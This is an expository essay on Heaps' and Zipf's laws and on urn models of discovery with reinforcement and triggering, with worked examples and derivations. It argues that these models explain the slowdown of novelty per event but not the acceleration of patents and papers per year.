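# Heaps' and Zipf's Laws as Tests of Growth Models of Discovery: What Reinforcement Models Explain and Why They Do Not Explain Acceleration

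## Novelty, repetition and two ways of counting time

Heaps' law and Zipf's law are two statistical regularities in sequences whose items recur, such as the words of a book or the songs a listener plays. Under Heaps' law, new items appear less and less often as the sequence gets longer. Under Zipf's law, a handful of items make up a large part of the sequence, and most items occur only a few times. Researchers first found both laws in written text and have since found them, at least roughly, in music listening, Wikipedia editing, the keywords of scientific papers and the classification codes of patents. The laws now serve as a test for mathematical models of discovery, because a model of how people come upon new things ought to produce both. Neither law refers to calendar time, so a model can pass this test without explaining why the number of patents and papers per year has multiplied for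 decades.

### Ten words, counted by hand

The sentence "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw me" has ten words. Each word is an event, and an event is a novelty if its word has not occurred before. D is the number of distinct words so far.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | the | cat | saw | the | dog | and | the | dog | saw | me |
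| Novelty? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first five words include four novelties and the last five include two, so D grows more slowly as the sentence goes on. The frequency ranking orders words by how often they are used. "The" is at rank 1 with three uses, followed by "saw" and "dog" with two each, and "cat", "and" and "me" with one each.

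The ranking does not depend on word order, but the growth of D does. Reordering the sentence as "the the the saw saw dog dog cat and me" reduces D after five words from 4 to 2. Ten words are far too few to reveal a law. The laws come from the same counting over thousands or millions of events.

### Heaps' law and Zipf's law

Write t for the number of events so far. Heaps' law is then

D(t) ∼ t^β, with β between 0 and 1,

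where ∼ means "grows in proportion to, once t is large". An exponent below 1 makes the growth sublinear: twice the events bring less than twice the distinct elements. With β = 0.45, doubling the length of a text raises its vocabulary by about 37 per cent, and doubling the vocabulary takes about 4.7 times as much text. The chance that the next event is a novelty falls as t^(β−1).

For Zipf's law, rank the elements from the most frequent to the least, and write f(R) for the frequency of the element at rank R:

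f(R) ∼ R^(−α).

With α = 1, the second word on the list occurs half as often as the top one and the third word a third as often. A larger α means a steeper drop.

Both laws are named after people who were not the first to describe them. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf studied the ranking at length, but he acknowledged that Jean-Baptiste Estoup, general secretary of the French stenographic institute, had noticed it before him. Harold Stanley Heaps set out his law in a 1978 book on information retrieval, but the linguist Gustav Herdan had published it in 1960. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) credits all four men, and *Untangling Herdan's law and Heaps' law* (Egghe, 2007) treats Herdan's and Heaps' versions as two formulations of one phenomenon.

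In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) joined about 4,600 English texts from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free e-books, in random order. The resulting sequence had some 280 million words, about 550,000 of them distinct ("tree" and "trees" count as two). D grew with an exponent β of about 0.45, which implies that roughly one word in every 1,100 was new at the end of the sequence. The same arithmetic gives one in 25 at the end of *Moby-Dick*, which has 252,571 words and a β of 0.60. Among other kinds of event, β was 0.56 for artists and 0.68 for songs on the music site Last.fm, 0.77 for pages edited on Wikipedia, and 0.78 for the tags that users of the bookmarking site del.icio.us attached to web pages.

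The Gutenberg word frequencies fit a single power law less well than the growth curve does. Between about rank 10 and rank 10,000 they fall with α close to 1, as in the textbook Zipf's law. Among rarer words they fall much more steeply, with α about 2.25. The rare words matter most here because a word that has not yet appeared is nearly always rare.

### How random draws turn one law into the other

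Suppose that an endless list of words follows Zipf's law with α above 1 and that its frequencies never change. Someone builds a text by drawing words from the list at random, each draw independent of the others. The frequencies have to add up to 1, which makes f(R) roughly (α−1)·R^(−α). After t draws, the word at rank R has come up t·f(R) times on average. Where that number is well above 1, the word has almost surely appeared, and where it is well below 1, the word probably has not. The boundary between seen and unseen words therefore lies near the rank where t·f(R) = 1. Nearly all the words ranked higher have appeared and few of the others have, so the rank at the boundary is roughly D itself:

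(α−1)·D^(−α) = 1/t, and so D = [(α−1)·t]^(1/α).

This is Heaps' law with β = 1/α. For α = 2, the formula gives 10 distinct words after 100 draws and 100 after 10,000. The true averages are nearer 13 and 138 because the argument only approximates the constant factor, but the number of distinct words still grows as the square root of the number of draws. When α is 1 or less, the same reasoning gives a β of 1 in the long run, with D growing almost in proportion to t.

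The Gutenberg numbers fit β = 1/α, since 1/2.25 is 0.44. *Moby-Dick* fits badly, because its measured α of 1.22 would give a β of 0.82 instead of 0.60. Tria and colleagues attribute this to a single book being too short to show the steep part of the ranking, so that a fit to the book alone understates α, while rare words already affect the growth of D.

There is some dispute about how generally the relation holds. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, derived it without random draws, assuming only that the ranking keeps a stable exponent as the sequence grows. They also showed that β = 1/α is a limit that real sequences can be far from reaching, especially when α is near 1. A formula that accounts for sequence length predicted β better in 34 of their 35 data sets. Boytsov (2017), in *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*, noted that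 the derivations he knew of all seemed to rely on independent draws. People do not choose songs independently, since they may play an album through or return to a favourite for a week. In 2026 Zimmerlin, Louail and colleagues found that such habits make the growth of D differ systematically from what the ranking would imply, in both music listening and web browsing, which is the shuffled-sentence effect on a large scale.

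*Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) is harsher, calling Heaps' law "not even a rough approximation of the reality" for a single growing text, because the real curve bends on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be straight. That seems too strong for very long sequences like the Gutenberg one, but it is a fair warning about short ones. The exponent β may change depending on which stretch of the curve it is fitted to.

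### Events and years

Physicists who study these laws measure time by the number of events so far. They call this intrinsic time, the t in the formulas above. Calendar time, written τ, is measured in days or years. The difference is easy to overlook when the events are words in a book, but it is very large when they are patents.

Suppose a patent office's patents follow Heaps' law with β = 0.5, so that D is the square root of t, and that the total number of patents quadruples every year.

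| Year | Patents that year | Total patents (t) | Distinct elements (D) | Novelties that year | Novelties per 100 patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 40 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 6,400 | 80 | 40 | 0.8 |

Novelty declines from one patent to the next, even though D doubles every year. Heaps' law fixes the relation between t and D but does not constrain how many patents arrive in a year, so the acceleration in this example comes entirely from the second column, which is an assumption.

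### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can describe several kinds of curve, which are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling takes. The three quantities below each take 40 years to double for the first time.

| Growth | What happens each year | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same amount is added | 40 years | 80 | 160 | 320 |
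| Exponential | The same percentage is added | 40 years | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hyperbolic | The percentage rises with size | 40 years | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The yearly increase of a quantity x is constant in the linear case, proportional to x in the exponential case, and proportional to x² in the simplest hyperbolic case. In the last row, the doubling times 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on add up to 80, so the quantity would double infinitely often within 80 years. The date at which such a curve would become infinite is called its finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic fit implies that the growth must change form before that date.

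The best-known case is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

Growth in patents and papers has been less extreme. *The gold-rush effect* (Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.4 million European patents and 7.0 million papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy from 1980 to 2020, and the yearly counts of both grew roughly exponentially. *The gerontocracy of science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) also describes the scientific literature as growing exponentially for decades. But over a period as short as forty years, hyperbolic growth far from its singularity can look much like exponential growth.

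### The adjacent possible

Most models that try to connect novelty with growth borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. When something in the adjacent possible becomes actual, things that were two steps away become one step away. A baby's first word is usually a simple one such as "mama" or "papa", and each word the child learns brings harder words within reach, so the hundredth is hard to predict. Similarly, sharing video over the internet was impractical when home connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second.

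Kauffman first used the idea of the adjacent possible for molecules and biological evolution. It was hard to test, and Tria and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that it had not been clear how to derive predictions from it. A larger adjacent possible means there is more to discover, but it does not determine how often discoveries happen, per event or per year.

### The puzzle and four answers to it

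Novelty slows down when counted per event, even as output per year speeds up. The patent office example shows that these facts are compatible, but it doesn't explain why the number of events per year keeps rising, or whether the process that slows novelty is related to that rise. Bellina and colleagues frame the problem this way. Their own data show only a mild slowdown, since they count each previously unseen combination of patent codes or keywords as a novelty, and such combinations kept appearing at a nearly constant rate per event. The slowdown is much clearer for words and songs.

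Researchers have offered four main answers. Tria and colleagues propose triggering, in which each novelty opens further possibilities while each use of an element makes its repetition more likely. They model this as draws from an urn. Kauffman and the physicists Marina Cortês, Andrew Liddle and Lee Smolin emphasize combination, because the possible combinations of existing elements multiply far faster than the elements themselves. In their TAP equation (for Theory of the Adjacent Possible), this produces explosive growth. Bellina and colleagues point to the number of explorers, the authors and inventors who produce the events. Novelties attract more explorers, and each keeps working at a steady pace. Many economists emphasize the limits on search. They hold that people can examine only a small part of what is possible and that new ideas get harder to find, so yearly output keeps growing only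 while research effort does.

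## The case for triggering: urns that reproduce Heaps' and Zipf's laws

Tria and colleagues built their triggering model, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2014, to produce both Heaps' and Zipf's laws. The model is an urn, a container of coloured balls from which someone draws at random. In George Pólya's classical urn, each drawn ball goes back with extra balls of the same colour, so a colour drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again. Tria and colleagues added triggering, in which the urn gains new colours only when a colour is drawn for the first time. The contents of the urn represent everything that could happen next, and the list of colours drawn so far represents everything that has happened.

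### Six draws by hand

The urn starts with N0 balls, all of different colours. Each colour stands for one element, such as a word, a song or an invention. A draw then works like this:

1. Take out a ball at random and write down its colour as the next event.
2. Put the ball back with ρ extra balls of the same colour (reinforcement).
3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν+1 balls, each of a colour the urn has never held (triggering).

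Suppose ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and the urn starts with one red and one blue ball. The first draw has to be a novelty. If it is red, the ball goes back with two more reds and two balls of new colours, one green and one yellow. The urn then holds six balls: three red, one blue, one green and one yellow. Three of the six have colours that have never been drawn, so the next draw has an even chance of being a novelty. Here is one possible continuation.

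| Draw | Colour | Novelty? | Balls in the urn afterwards | Balls of never-drawn colours | Chance that the next draw is a novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yes | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | red | no | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | green | yes | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 4 | red | no | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 5 | red | no | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 6 | blue | yes | 20 | 5 | 25% |

A repeat always lowers the chance that the next draw is a novelty, because it adds only balls of a colour already drawn. Here, a novelty raises that chance only if the chance was below 25 per cent, because each novelty adds four balls to the urn but increases the number in never-drawn colours by only one.

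The same bookkeeping shows that the long-run trend in novelties depends on whether ρ or ν is larger. Let T be the number of balls in the urn and P the chance that a draw is a novelty, and suppose P is small. A repeat lowers P by about ρP/T, and nearly every draw is a repeat. A novelty raises P by about ν/T, but only a fraction P of draws are novelties. The average change in P per draw is therefore about (ν−ρ)P/T. When ρ is larger than ν, novelties become steadily rarer, and triggering only slows the decline.

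### The rate equation and its three regimes

The expected growth of D, now a count of colours, follows from the chance that the next draw is a novelty:

dD/dt = (N0 + νD) / (N0 + (ν+1)D + ρt).

The numerator is the number of balls of never-drawn colours. The urn starts with N0 of them, and each novelty uses up one and brings in ν+1, for a net gain of ν. The denominator is the total number of balls: N0 at the start, ν+1 more for each novelty and ρ more for every draw. After the sixth draw in the table, the numerator is 2 + 1×3 = 5 and the denominator is 2 + 2×3 + 2×6 = 20. Time t is measured in draws rather than years. The equation is an approximation because it treats D and t as continuous although both increase in whole steps, and it becomes more accurate as they grow.

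The equation is easiest to solve upside down, by asking how many draws the next novelty will take. In a long run N0 hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

dt/dD = (ν+1)/ν + (ρ/ν)·(t/D).

When ν and ρ differ, the solution is

t = C·D^(ρ/ν) + [(ν+1)/(ν−ρ)]·D,

where C is a constant that depends on how the run began. The larger of the two terms decides how D grows.

- **ν below ρ.** The power ρ/ν is above 1, so the first term outgrows the second. Then t grows as D^(ρ/ν), which means that D grows as t^(ν/ρ). This is Heaps' law with β = ν/ρ.
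- **ν equal to ρ.** The formula fails because it divides by zero. Solving this case separately gives t ≈ [(ν+1)/ν]·D·log D, so D grows as t/log t, a little more slowly than t itself.
- **ν above ρ.** The second term wins, and D ≈ [(ν−ρ)/(ν+1)]·t. A constant share of draws are novelties. With ν = 3 and ρ = 1, the share is one half.

Tria and colleagues reached these results by another route, working with the ratio D/t. The inverted equation comes from *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, Petri and Tria, 2025), which also keeps N0 and so gives the whole curve, not only its behaviour at large t. For the urn in the table, the solution is t = ¾D² + D. The urn takes 85 draws to reach 10 colours, 7,600 to reach 100 and 751,000 to reach 1,000, by which point only about one draw in 1,500 is a novelty. The starting stock does not affect the exponent, but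 it does affect D. With 200 starting colours instead of 2, the urn would in the long run show about ten times as many distinct colours after the same number of draws.

Replacing a random process with a smooth equation needs some justification. Mastrototaro (2018), in *A mathematical model for the emergence of innovations*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, proved both the Heaps and the Zipf result. Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Taylor's Law in Innovation Processes*, used existing theorems about urns to show that when ν is below ρ, the ratio of D to t^(ν/ρ) converges in each run to a number that depends on chance. Two runs of the same urn therefore share an exponent, but D may remain larger in one than in the other indefinitely.

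### Zipf's law from the same draws

When ν is below ρ, the urn holds about ρt balls after a large number t of draws, and a colour drawn n times has about ρn of them. The chance of drawing that colour next is therefore about n/t, so its count grows in proportion to t. By draw t, a colour first drawn at draw s has been drawn about t/s times on average. After a million draws, a colour first drawn at draw 100 has been drawn about 10,000 times, and one first drawn at draw 10,000 about 100 times.

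The frequency ranking thus roughly follows the order of arrival. The rank R of a colour is about the number of colours that had arrived by draw s, which grows as s^(ν/ρ). Turned around, s grows as R^(ρ/ν). The colour's frequency is about 1/s, so

f(R) ∼ R^(−ρ/ν), and α = ρ/ν.

A similar argument gives the same formula when ν is above ρ, where α falls below 1. When ν is below ρ, the two exponents obey β = 1/α, as they do for independent draws from a Zipf list. The urn produces both laws without either being built in, which Tria and colleagues regard as its main achievement. They also let ρ and ν vary randomly at every draw, with averages of 8 and 5, and the exponents stayed the same even when the variation was extreme.

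The link between rank and arrival is also the simple urn's least realistic feature. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* (2017) points out that in this model the earliest elements always keep most of the attention. A song released this year could overtake the first songs in the sequence only by luck, whereas real songs often overtake older ones. The paper then modifies the urn so that later arrivals can overtake earlier ones.

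### Taking out one ingredient at a time

Removing reinforcement and triggering tests whether the model needs both. The table gives the approximate average number of distinct colours in four urns.

| Urn | After 100 draws | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement and triggering (ρ = 2, ν = 1, N0 = 2) | 11 | 115 | 1,154 |
| Reinforcement, fixed stock of 1,000 colours (ρ = 2) | 87 | 782 | 978 |
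| Hoppe's urn (θ = 1) | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Triggering without reinforcement (ρ = 0, ν = 1, N0 = 2) | 53 | 5,008 | about 500,000 |

The fixed stock is Pólya's urn with many colours and no new ones. Tria and colleagues worked through it in 2018 to answer an obvious objection, that one could simply put every possibility into the urn at the start. The number of distinct colours is then

D = N0·[1 − (1 + ρt/N0)^(−1/ρ)].

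At first almost every draw is a novelty, and D grows in proportion to t. Later D levels off at N0. A larger stock delays the levelling off but does not produce a power law, because the slope on logarithmic axes keeps falling from 1 towards 0. Over a short range such a curve could be mistaken for Heaps' law, so the comparison is informative only for data that keep the same slope over a long range.

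Fred Hoppe designed his urn in 1984 for a problem in genetics. It begins with a single black ball of weight θ, which stands for mutation. Drawing the black ball adds one ball of a new colour, and drawing a coloured ball adds a copy of it. The chance of a novelty after t draws is θ/(θ+t), whatever has happened before, so the number of colours D grows only as θ·log(1 + t/θ). With θ = 1, a million draws produce about 14 colours on average. Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamics on expanding spaces* that frequencies in this urn fall exponentially with rank, so it reproduces neither Heaps' law nor Zipf's law.

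Setting ν = 0 in the urn with triggering gives the same logarithmic growth, because each novelty then adds one new colour to replace the one it has used up, and the stock of never-drawn colours stays constant. Like Hoppe's urn, this urn never runs out of new colours, so an endless supply is not enough for Heaps' law. The stock of never-drawn colours has to grow with the number of novelties, which happens only when ν is above zero.

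The last row of the table follows from the rate equation with ρ = 0. Without reinforcement there is no slowdown, and half of all draws are novelties however long the process runs. No colour dominates either, and even the first one drawn comes up only about 13 times in a million draws. Reinforcement causes the slowdown, and triggering limits it to a power law.

### Books, songs, wikis and tags

The 2014 paper compared the urn with growth curves for books, music, Wikipedia pages and tags, and defined a novelty differently for each.

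| Sequence | Size | What the paper counts as a novelty | β | α implied by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 280 million words | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| Last.fm songs | 19 million plays by 1,000 users | A user's first play of a song | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Last.fm artists | The same plays | A user's first play of an artist | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| Wikipedia | Edits up to March 2012 | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 1.30 |
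| del.icio.us | 140 million tags | A new tag, or a user's first use of a tag | 0.78 | 1.28 |

The growth curves show the number of distinct songs, pages or tags, D, in a single sequence that combines everyone's activity. A song that a thousand people discover separately adds 1 to D, although it counts as a thousand novelties under the definition in the table.

The urn can match any β between 0 and 1, because ν/ρ is free to vary. The Gutenberg curve needs a ratio of 0.45, for example ν = 9 and ρ = 20. Matching β is therefore a weak test. The ranking is a better test, because the same ratio also fixes α. The paper draws lines with slope 1/β over the rankings, and the rare elements follow them in every data set. It does not claim to fit the rest of the ranking, where common words and songs follow different patterns. The ranking is still a mild test, since independent draws from a fixed Zipf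 distribution would also pass it.

Tria and colleagues looked separately at nine Wikipedia editors and found that the number of different articles each had edited grew in proportion to their total edits. One had made 128,802 edits to 78,961 articles. The editors' rankings had α between 0.41 and 1.06. The urn gives linear growth for α up to 1, so eight of the nine fit the regime with ν above ρ and the ninth falls just outside it. But the pooled Wikipedia data have β = 0.77, which requires ν below ρ, so no single pair of values for ν and ρ can describe both the individual editors and the pooled data.

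The ratio also does not measure inventiveness in any simple way. The *Odyssey* has a β of 0.70 in Homer's Greek and 0.50 in the English translations by Alexander Pope and Samuel Butler. Greek words take many more endings, and each form counts as a separate word.

### Related novelties come in clusters

A more basic gap in the simple urn is that the new balls added after a novelty are each no likelier to be drawn next than any other ball. In real life, someone who discovers a singer often plays her other songs soon afterwards. To capture this, Tria and colleagues built a second version, with semantic triggering, in which every ball has a label as well as a colour, and the ν+1 colours that enter together share a new label.

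At each draw, a ball has full weight if any of the following holds:

- it has the same label as the ball drawn last;
- it is of the colour whose first draw brought that label into the urn;
- it is of a colour that the last-drawn colour itself brought in.

All other balls have a weight η of at most 1, and a ball's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. The model is the simple urn when η = 1, and at smaller values it tends to keep drawing related elements.

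The semantic urn still produces Heaps' and Zipf's laws. Its exponent β lies between νη/ρ and ν/ρ, with both limits capped at 1. In the run compared with data, ρ was 8, ν was 10 and η was 0.3. With those values, the simple urn would have given linear growth, but the semantic urn had a β of about 0.375. It can also produce a ranking with two slopes, as in the Gutenberg data.

The next test was for clustering in the data, using labels that depended on the source. The label was the artist for Last.fm and, for Wikipedia, the page that had first linked to the edited page. Words and tags had no ready classification, so each counted as its own label.

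One test used entropy, a measure of how evenly things are spread. Suppose that a label occurs k times. Cut the sequence from its first occurrence onwards into k equal parts and count the occurrences in each part, f₁ to f_k. The normalised entropy is

S = −Σ (f_i/k)·log(f_i/k) / log k.

S equals 1 if every part contains one occurrence and 0 if a single part contains them all. If a label occurs four times and the parts contain 2, 1, 1 and 0 occurrences, S is 0.75. The other test measured the intervals between successive occurrences of a label, since clustering produces many short intervals.

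Both tests need a baseline, because some clustering arises by chance. The sequences were therefore shuffled in two ways, once as a whole and once only after each label's first appearance. The real sequences had lower entropy and more short intervals than the shuffled ones. The same held for single books, including *David Copperfield* and the Greek *Iliad*, and for single users. In the Wikipedia and Last.fm data, repeats of the same item by the same user had been removed, so they cannot explain the result. The semantic urn showed the same broad pattern.

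This is the best evidence in the 2014 paper that novelties are related to one another, but it is weaker evidence that one novelty opens the way to the next. Three Last.fm listeners showed a dip in entropy at around ten plays, and the paper suggests that people who hear one song tend to play the whole album. But songs on an album cluster because a record company put them together, whether or not hearing the first one created new possibilities for the listener. The paper acknowledges that its data show only what people did, not the possibilities that each novelty created.

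### Gaps between novelties

Santoro and colleagues devised a stricter test in 2025. They used a variant of the urn that adds the same number of balls at every draw and has the same exponents as the original. Statisticians call it the Poisson–Dirichlet process. They fitted it to the growth curve of each of seven data sets, which fixed ν/ρ and N0/ρ, and then calculated how long the stretches without any novelty should be. They made no further adjustments, so the prediction could easily have been wrong.

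The calculated gaps matched the real ones very closely for the software site GitHub and for Twitter, both for the items people used and for the arrival of new users. The GitHub data covered 14 million actions on 1.5 million projects. Last.fm had slightly more long gaps than the urn, and the words of Wikipedia pages and Gutenberg books had far more.

A collection of books may reflect many processes rather than one. Fitting a separate urn to each book and each Wikipedia page, generating an artificial text from each urn, and joining the texts end to end reproduced the proportions of long gaps in both collections. It did not explain a distinctive pattern among the short gaps in the Gutenberg books. A single urn could also imitate the gaps in the whole Wikipedia collection, but only with ν = 2 and ρ = 9, a ratio ν/ρ of 0.22, whereas the growth curve required a ratio of about 0.62.

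These results strengthen the case for the urn model where many people contribute to a single stream, as on GitHub. They also show that the growth curve alone is weak evidence for the model, since the Gutenberg books follow Heaps' law well but their gaps do not match those a single urn produces.

### How much the authors claim

In the 2013 version, Tria and colleagues wrote that the model solves the long-standing problem of where the two laws come from. The published version calls the model "a possible solution" and cites a different mechanism, by Martin Gerlach and Eduardo Altmann, that also yields both laws. MIT Technology Review's *Mathematical Model Reveals the Patterns of How Innovations Arise* more boldly called the reproduction of the laws a mathematical first.

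The 2014 paper also distinguishes innovations, which are new to the world, from novelties in a narrower sense, which may be new only to one person. A tag that nobody has used before is an innovation, and an old song heard for the first time is a novelty. Because data of both kinds showed the same patterns, the paper suggests that both come from the same expansion of the adjacent possible. The similarity is weak evidence for this at best, because several quite different processes produce Heaps' and Zipf's laws.

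In their most general claim, from 2018, Tria and colleagues argue that an expanding space of possibilities is sufficient to explain both laws, along with Taylor's law on how much D varies between sequences. They conjecture that it is also necessary, and say that no one has found a satisfactory explanation without it.

"Sufficient" needs qualifying, because in the paper's own comparison, Hoppe's urn expands forever but does not reproduce the two laws. An urn reproduces them if its stock of untried possibilities grows with each novelty and reinforcement outweighs that growth.

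The conjecture about necessity depends on what counts as an explanation. Independent draws from an infinite Zipf-distributed list also produce Heaps' law, even though the list never expands. Tria and colleagues reply that this assumes Zipf's law, and that such draws vary less from one sequence to the next than real texts do. The second point is factual and carries more weight. It is fair to ask a theory to explain Zipf's law rather than assume it, but their own model does so only in part, because it takes the number ν+1 as given. That number stands in for all the ways people make new things, such as recombining old ones or finding new uses for them, which Tria and colleagues leave in what they call a black box.

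## Why a triggering urn by itself cannot show acceleration

The urn measures time in draws, so without an added assumption about how fast the draws occur, it cannot explain why the number of patents and papers per year keeps rising. The one good reply to this objection is to give each ball its own clock that determines when it is drawn, which makes the same urn grow exponentially.

### One draw, at most one novelty

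Each draw produces at most one new colour, so D is at most t after t draws. Tria and colleagues rely on this in their 2020 paper on Taylor's law, where D/t always lies between 0 and 1.

The limit holds for every choice of ν and ρ, because each draw picks only one colour, however many a discovery adds to the urn. With ν = 1,000 and ρ = 1, each novelty adds 1,001 new colours, and in the long run 99.8 per cent of draws are novelties. Increasing ν to a million raises that share by less than 0.2 percentage points. Novelties may become more frequent for a while, but there can never be more than one per draw.

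The limit assumes one element per event, but a patent usually has several classification codes, so it can introduce several new ones. If t counts patents and no patent has more than ten codes, D is at most 10t, so the limit is still a straight line. D could outgrow every straight line only if the number of codes per patent grew without bound.

### The same draws on three calendars

The urn's rules do not specify when each draw happens. The earlier urn with ρ = 2, ν = 1 and two starting colours shows 10 colours after about 85 draws, 100 after 7,600 and 1,000 after 751,000. Suppose the 85th draw happens at the start of year 0, and the total number of draws then grows in one of three ways.

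| Growth in the total number of draws | 100 colours | 1,000 colours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1,000 more draws each year | after 7.5 years | after 751 years |
| Exponential: doubles every 15 years | after 97 years | after 197 years |
| Hyperbolic: would become infinite after 100 years | after 98.9 years | four days before the 100 years are up |

The yearly count of new colours would show a long slowdown in the first case, steady percentage growth in the second and an explosion in the third. The draws and their order are the same in all three cases, so the growth curve of D against t (β = 0.5) and the frequency ranking (α = 2) are also the same.

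A good fit to Heaps' and Zipf's laws is therefore no evidence about whether discovery speeds up over calendar time. Nor does exponential growth in patenting count as evidence against the urn model.

### Converting draws into years

The link between the two kinds of time is the chain rule of calculus, which Bellina and colleagues also use in *The gold-rush effect*:

dD/dτ = (dD/dt) × (dt/dτ).

Novelties per year equal novelties per draw times draws per year. The urn gives only novelties per draw, which fall as t^(β−1) under Heaps' law. Novelties per year can therefore rise only if draws per year rise fast enough to offset that decline.

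If the total number of draws grows as a power of calendar time, τ^k, then D grows as τ^(βk), which accelerates only if k is greater than 1/β. With β = 0.5, the total must grow faster than the square of time. If draws per year rise by the same amount every year, the increase in draws only offsets the fall in novelties per draw, and novelties per year stay constant.

Exponential growth is simpler. If t grows as e^(gτ), then

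D ∼ e^(βgτ).

Distinct elements grow at β times the rate of events, so they take 1/β times as long to double. If events double every 15 years, distinct elements double every 30 years when β is 0.5, every 33 years with the Gutenberg exponent of 0.45, and about every 19 years with the Wikipedia exponent of 0.77.

Hyperbolic growth also keeps its form. If t grows as 1/(τ_s − τ)^m, where τ_s is the date of the singularity, then D grows as 1/(τ_s − τ)^(βm), which diverges on the same date but less steeply.

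In each case the events determine the shape of the curve, and the urn only slows its growth. The same would be true of any other model with the same β. The urn leaves out the growth rate g, which ρ, ν and N0 do not determine.

### A clock for every ball

The strongest reply is that the urn has a natural clock if its balls act independently. Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin used this idea, known as embedding the urn in continuous time, to prove theorems about urns in 1968. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains the method.

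We can give every ball a clock that rings at random moments, on average once per unit of time, independently of the others. When a ball's clock rings, that ball counts as drawn and the urn's usual rules apply. Each added ball gets its own clock.

At any moment, every ball is equally likely to ring next, so the sequence of colours has exactly the same probabilities as in the ordinary urn, and Heaps' and Zipf's laws both carry over. But draws now speed up as the urn fills, because an urn with twice as many balls rings twice as often.

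To work out how much they speed up, it is enough to follow two kinds of ball, as Tria and colleagues did in 2020 for the ordinary urn. Let U be the number of unseen balls, those whose colour has never come up, and S the number of all the others. When an unseen ball rings, U loses that ball and gains ν+1, while S gains the ball and its ρ copies. When any other ball rings, S gains ρ. On average, then,

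dU/dτ = νU,
dS/dτ = ρS + (ρ+1)U.

The first equation gives U = N0·e^(ντ). Novelties occur at the rate U, so

D = (N0/ν)·(e^(ντ) − 1).

When ρ is greater than ν, the seen balls soon far outnumber the unseen ones, and both S and the number of draws t grow as e^(ρτ). D grows as e^(ντ), which is e^(ρτ) to the power ν/ρ, so D grows as t^(ν/ρ). This is Heaps' law with the usual exponent.

For the urn with ρ = 2, ν = 1 and N0 = 2, the number of distinct colours is D = 2(e^τ − 1) and the number of draws is t = 3e^(2τ) − 4e^τ + 1. Eliminating τ gives t = ¾D² + D, the same curve as the ordinary rate equation. If each ball rings about once every 43 years, draws double every 15 years and distinct colours every 30.

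*Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) proves a general theorem that covers this urn. The number of balls of each kind, divided by its growth trend, converges to a positive random number. Two urns with the same ρ and ν therefore eventually grow at the same percentage rate, but one may stay ahead by a constant factor, as if it had started earlier. When ν is above ρ, draws and novelties both grow as e^(ντ). When ν equals ρ, draws grow slightly faster than exponentially, as τ·e^(ρτ).

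The equation for U does not contain ρ, so on this clock reinforcement adds repeats without changing how many colours have appeared by a given date. Novelties grow at a steady percentage rate and repeats at a higher one, so novelties become a shrinking share of events even as more of them appear every year. This reply is substantive because it shows that a single process can produce both the slowdown per event and the acceleration per year.

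### Why this clock cannot produce a singularity

The reply does not extend to hyperbolic growth. A ring adds at most ν+ρ+1 balls, so the average number of balls cannot grow faster than e^((ν+ρ+1)τ), which is finite on every date. Probabilists speak of an "explosion" when infinitely many draws happen in a finite time. Janson points out that, by a well-known condition, this cannot happen if the average number of balls added per draw is finite, even if the number varies at random from draw to draw.

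Stronger reinforcement would not help. Pemantle describes a variant, first analysed by Herman Rubin, in which the rate at which a colour gains balls can be any function of how many it has. If a colour with n balls gains another at the rate n², the average waits for its second, third and fourth balls are 1, 1/4 and 1/9 of a time unit, and so on. These waits add up to about 1.64 units, so the colour would have infinitely many balls after that time, on average.

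If seen colours followed this rule in an urn with triggering, the number of draws would become infinite at a finite date. The number of novelties, D, would still be finite on that date, because each unseen ball would be drawn at the same rate as before. The explosion would consist of repeats, eventually of a single colour.

### What would justify the clock

A constant rate per ball is only one way to assign times to the draws. Suppose that each ball is drawn at a rate c, which may change but is always the same for every ball. The probability of any sequence of draws does not depend on c, so neither do Heaps' and Zipf's laws. If the urn holds T balls, draws occur at a total rate of cT.

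- If c is constant, draws grow exponentially.
- If c falls as 1/T, the urn as a whole rings at a steady rate. Draws grow linearly and novelties per year decline.
- If c rises in proportion to T, the growth of T is proportional to T², which is hyperbolic and leads to a singularity.

The reply therefore needs a reason why c should be constant, that is, why each ball should keep producing events at the same rate however many balls there are.

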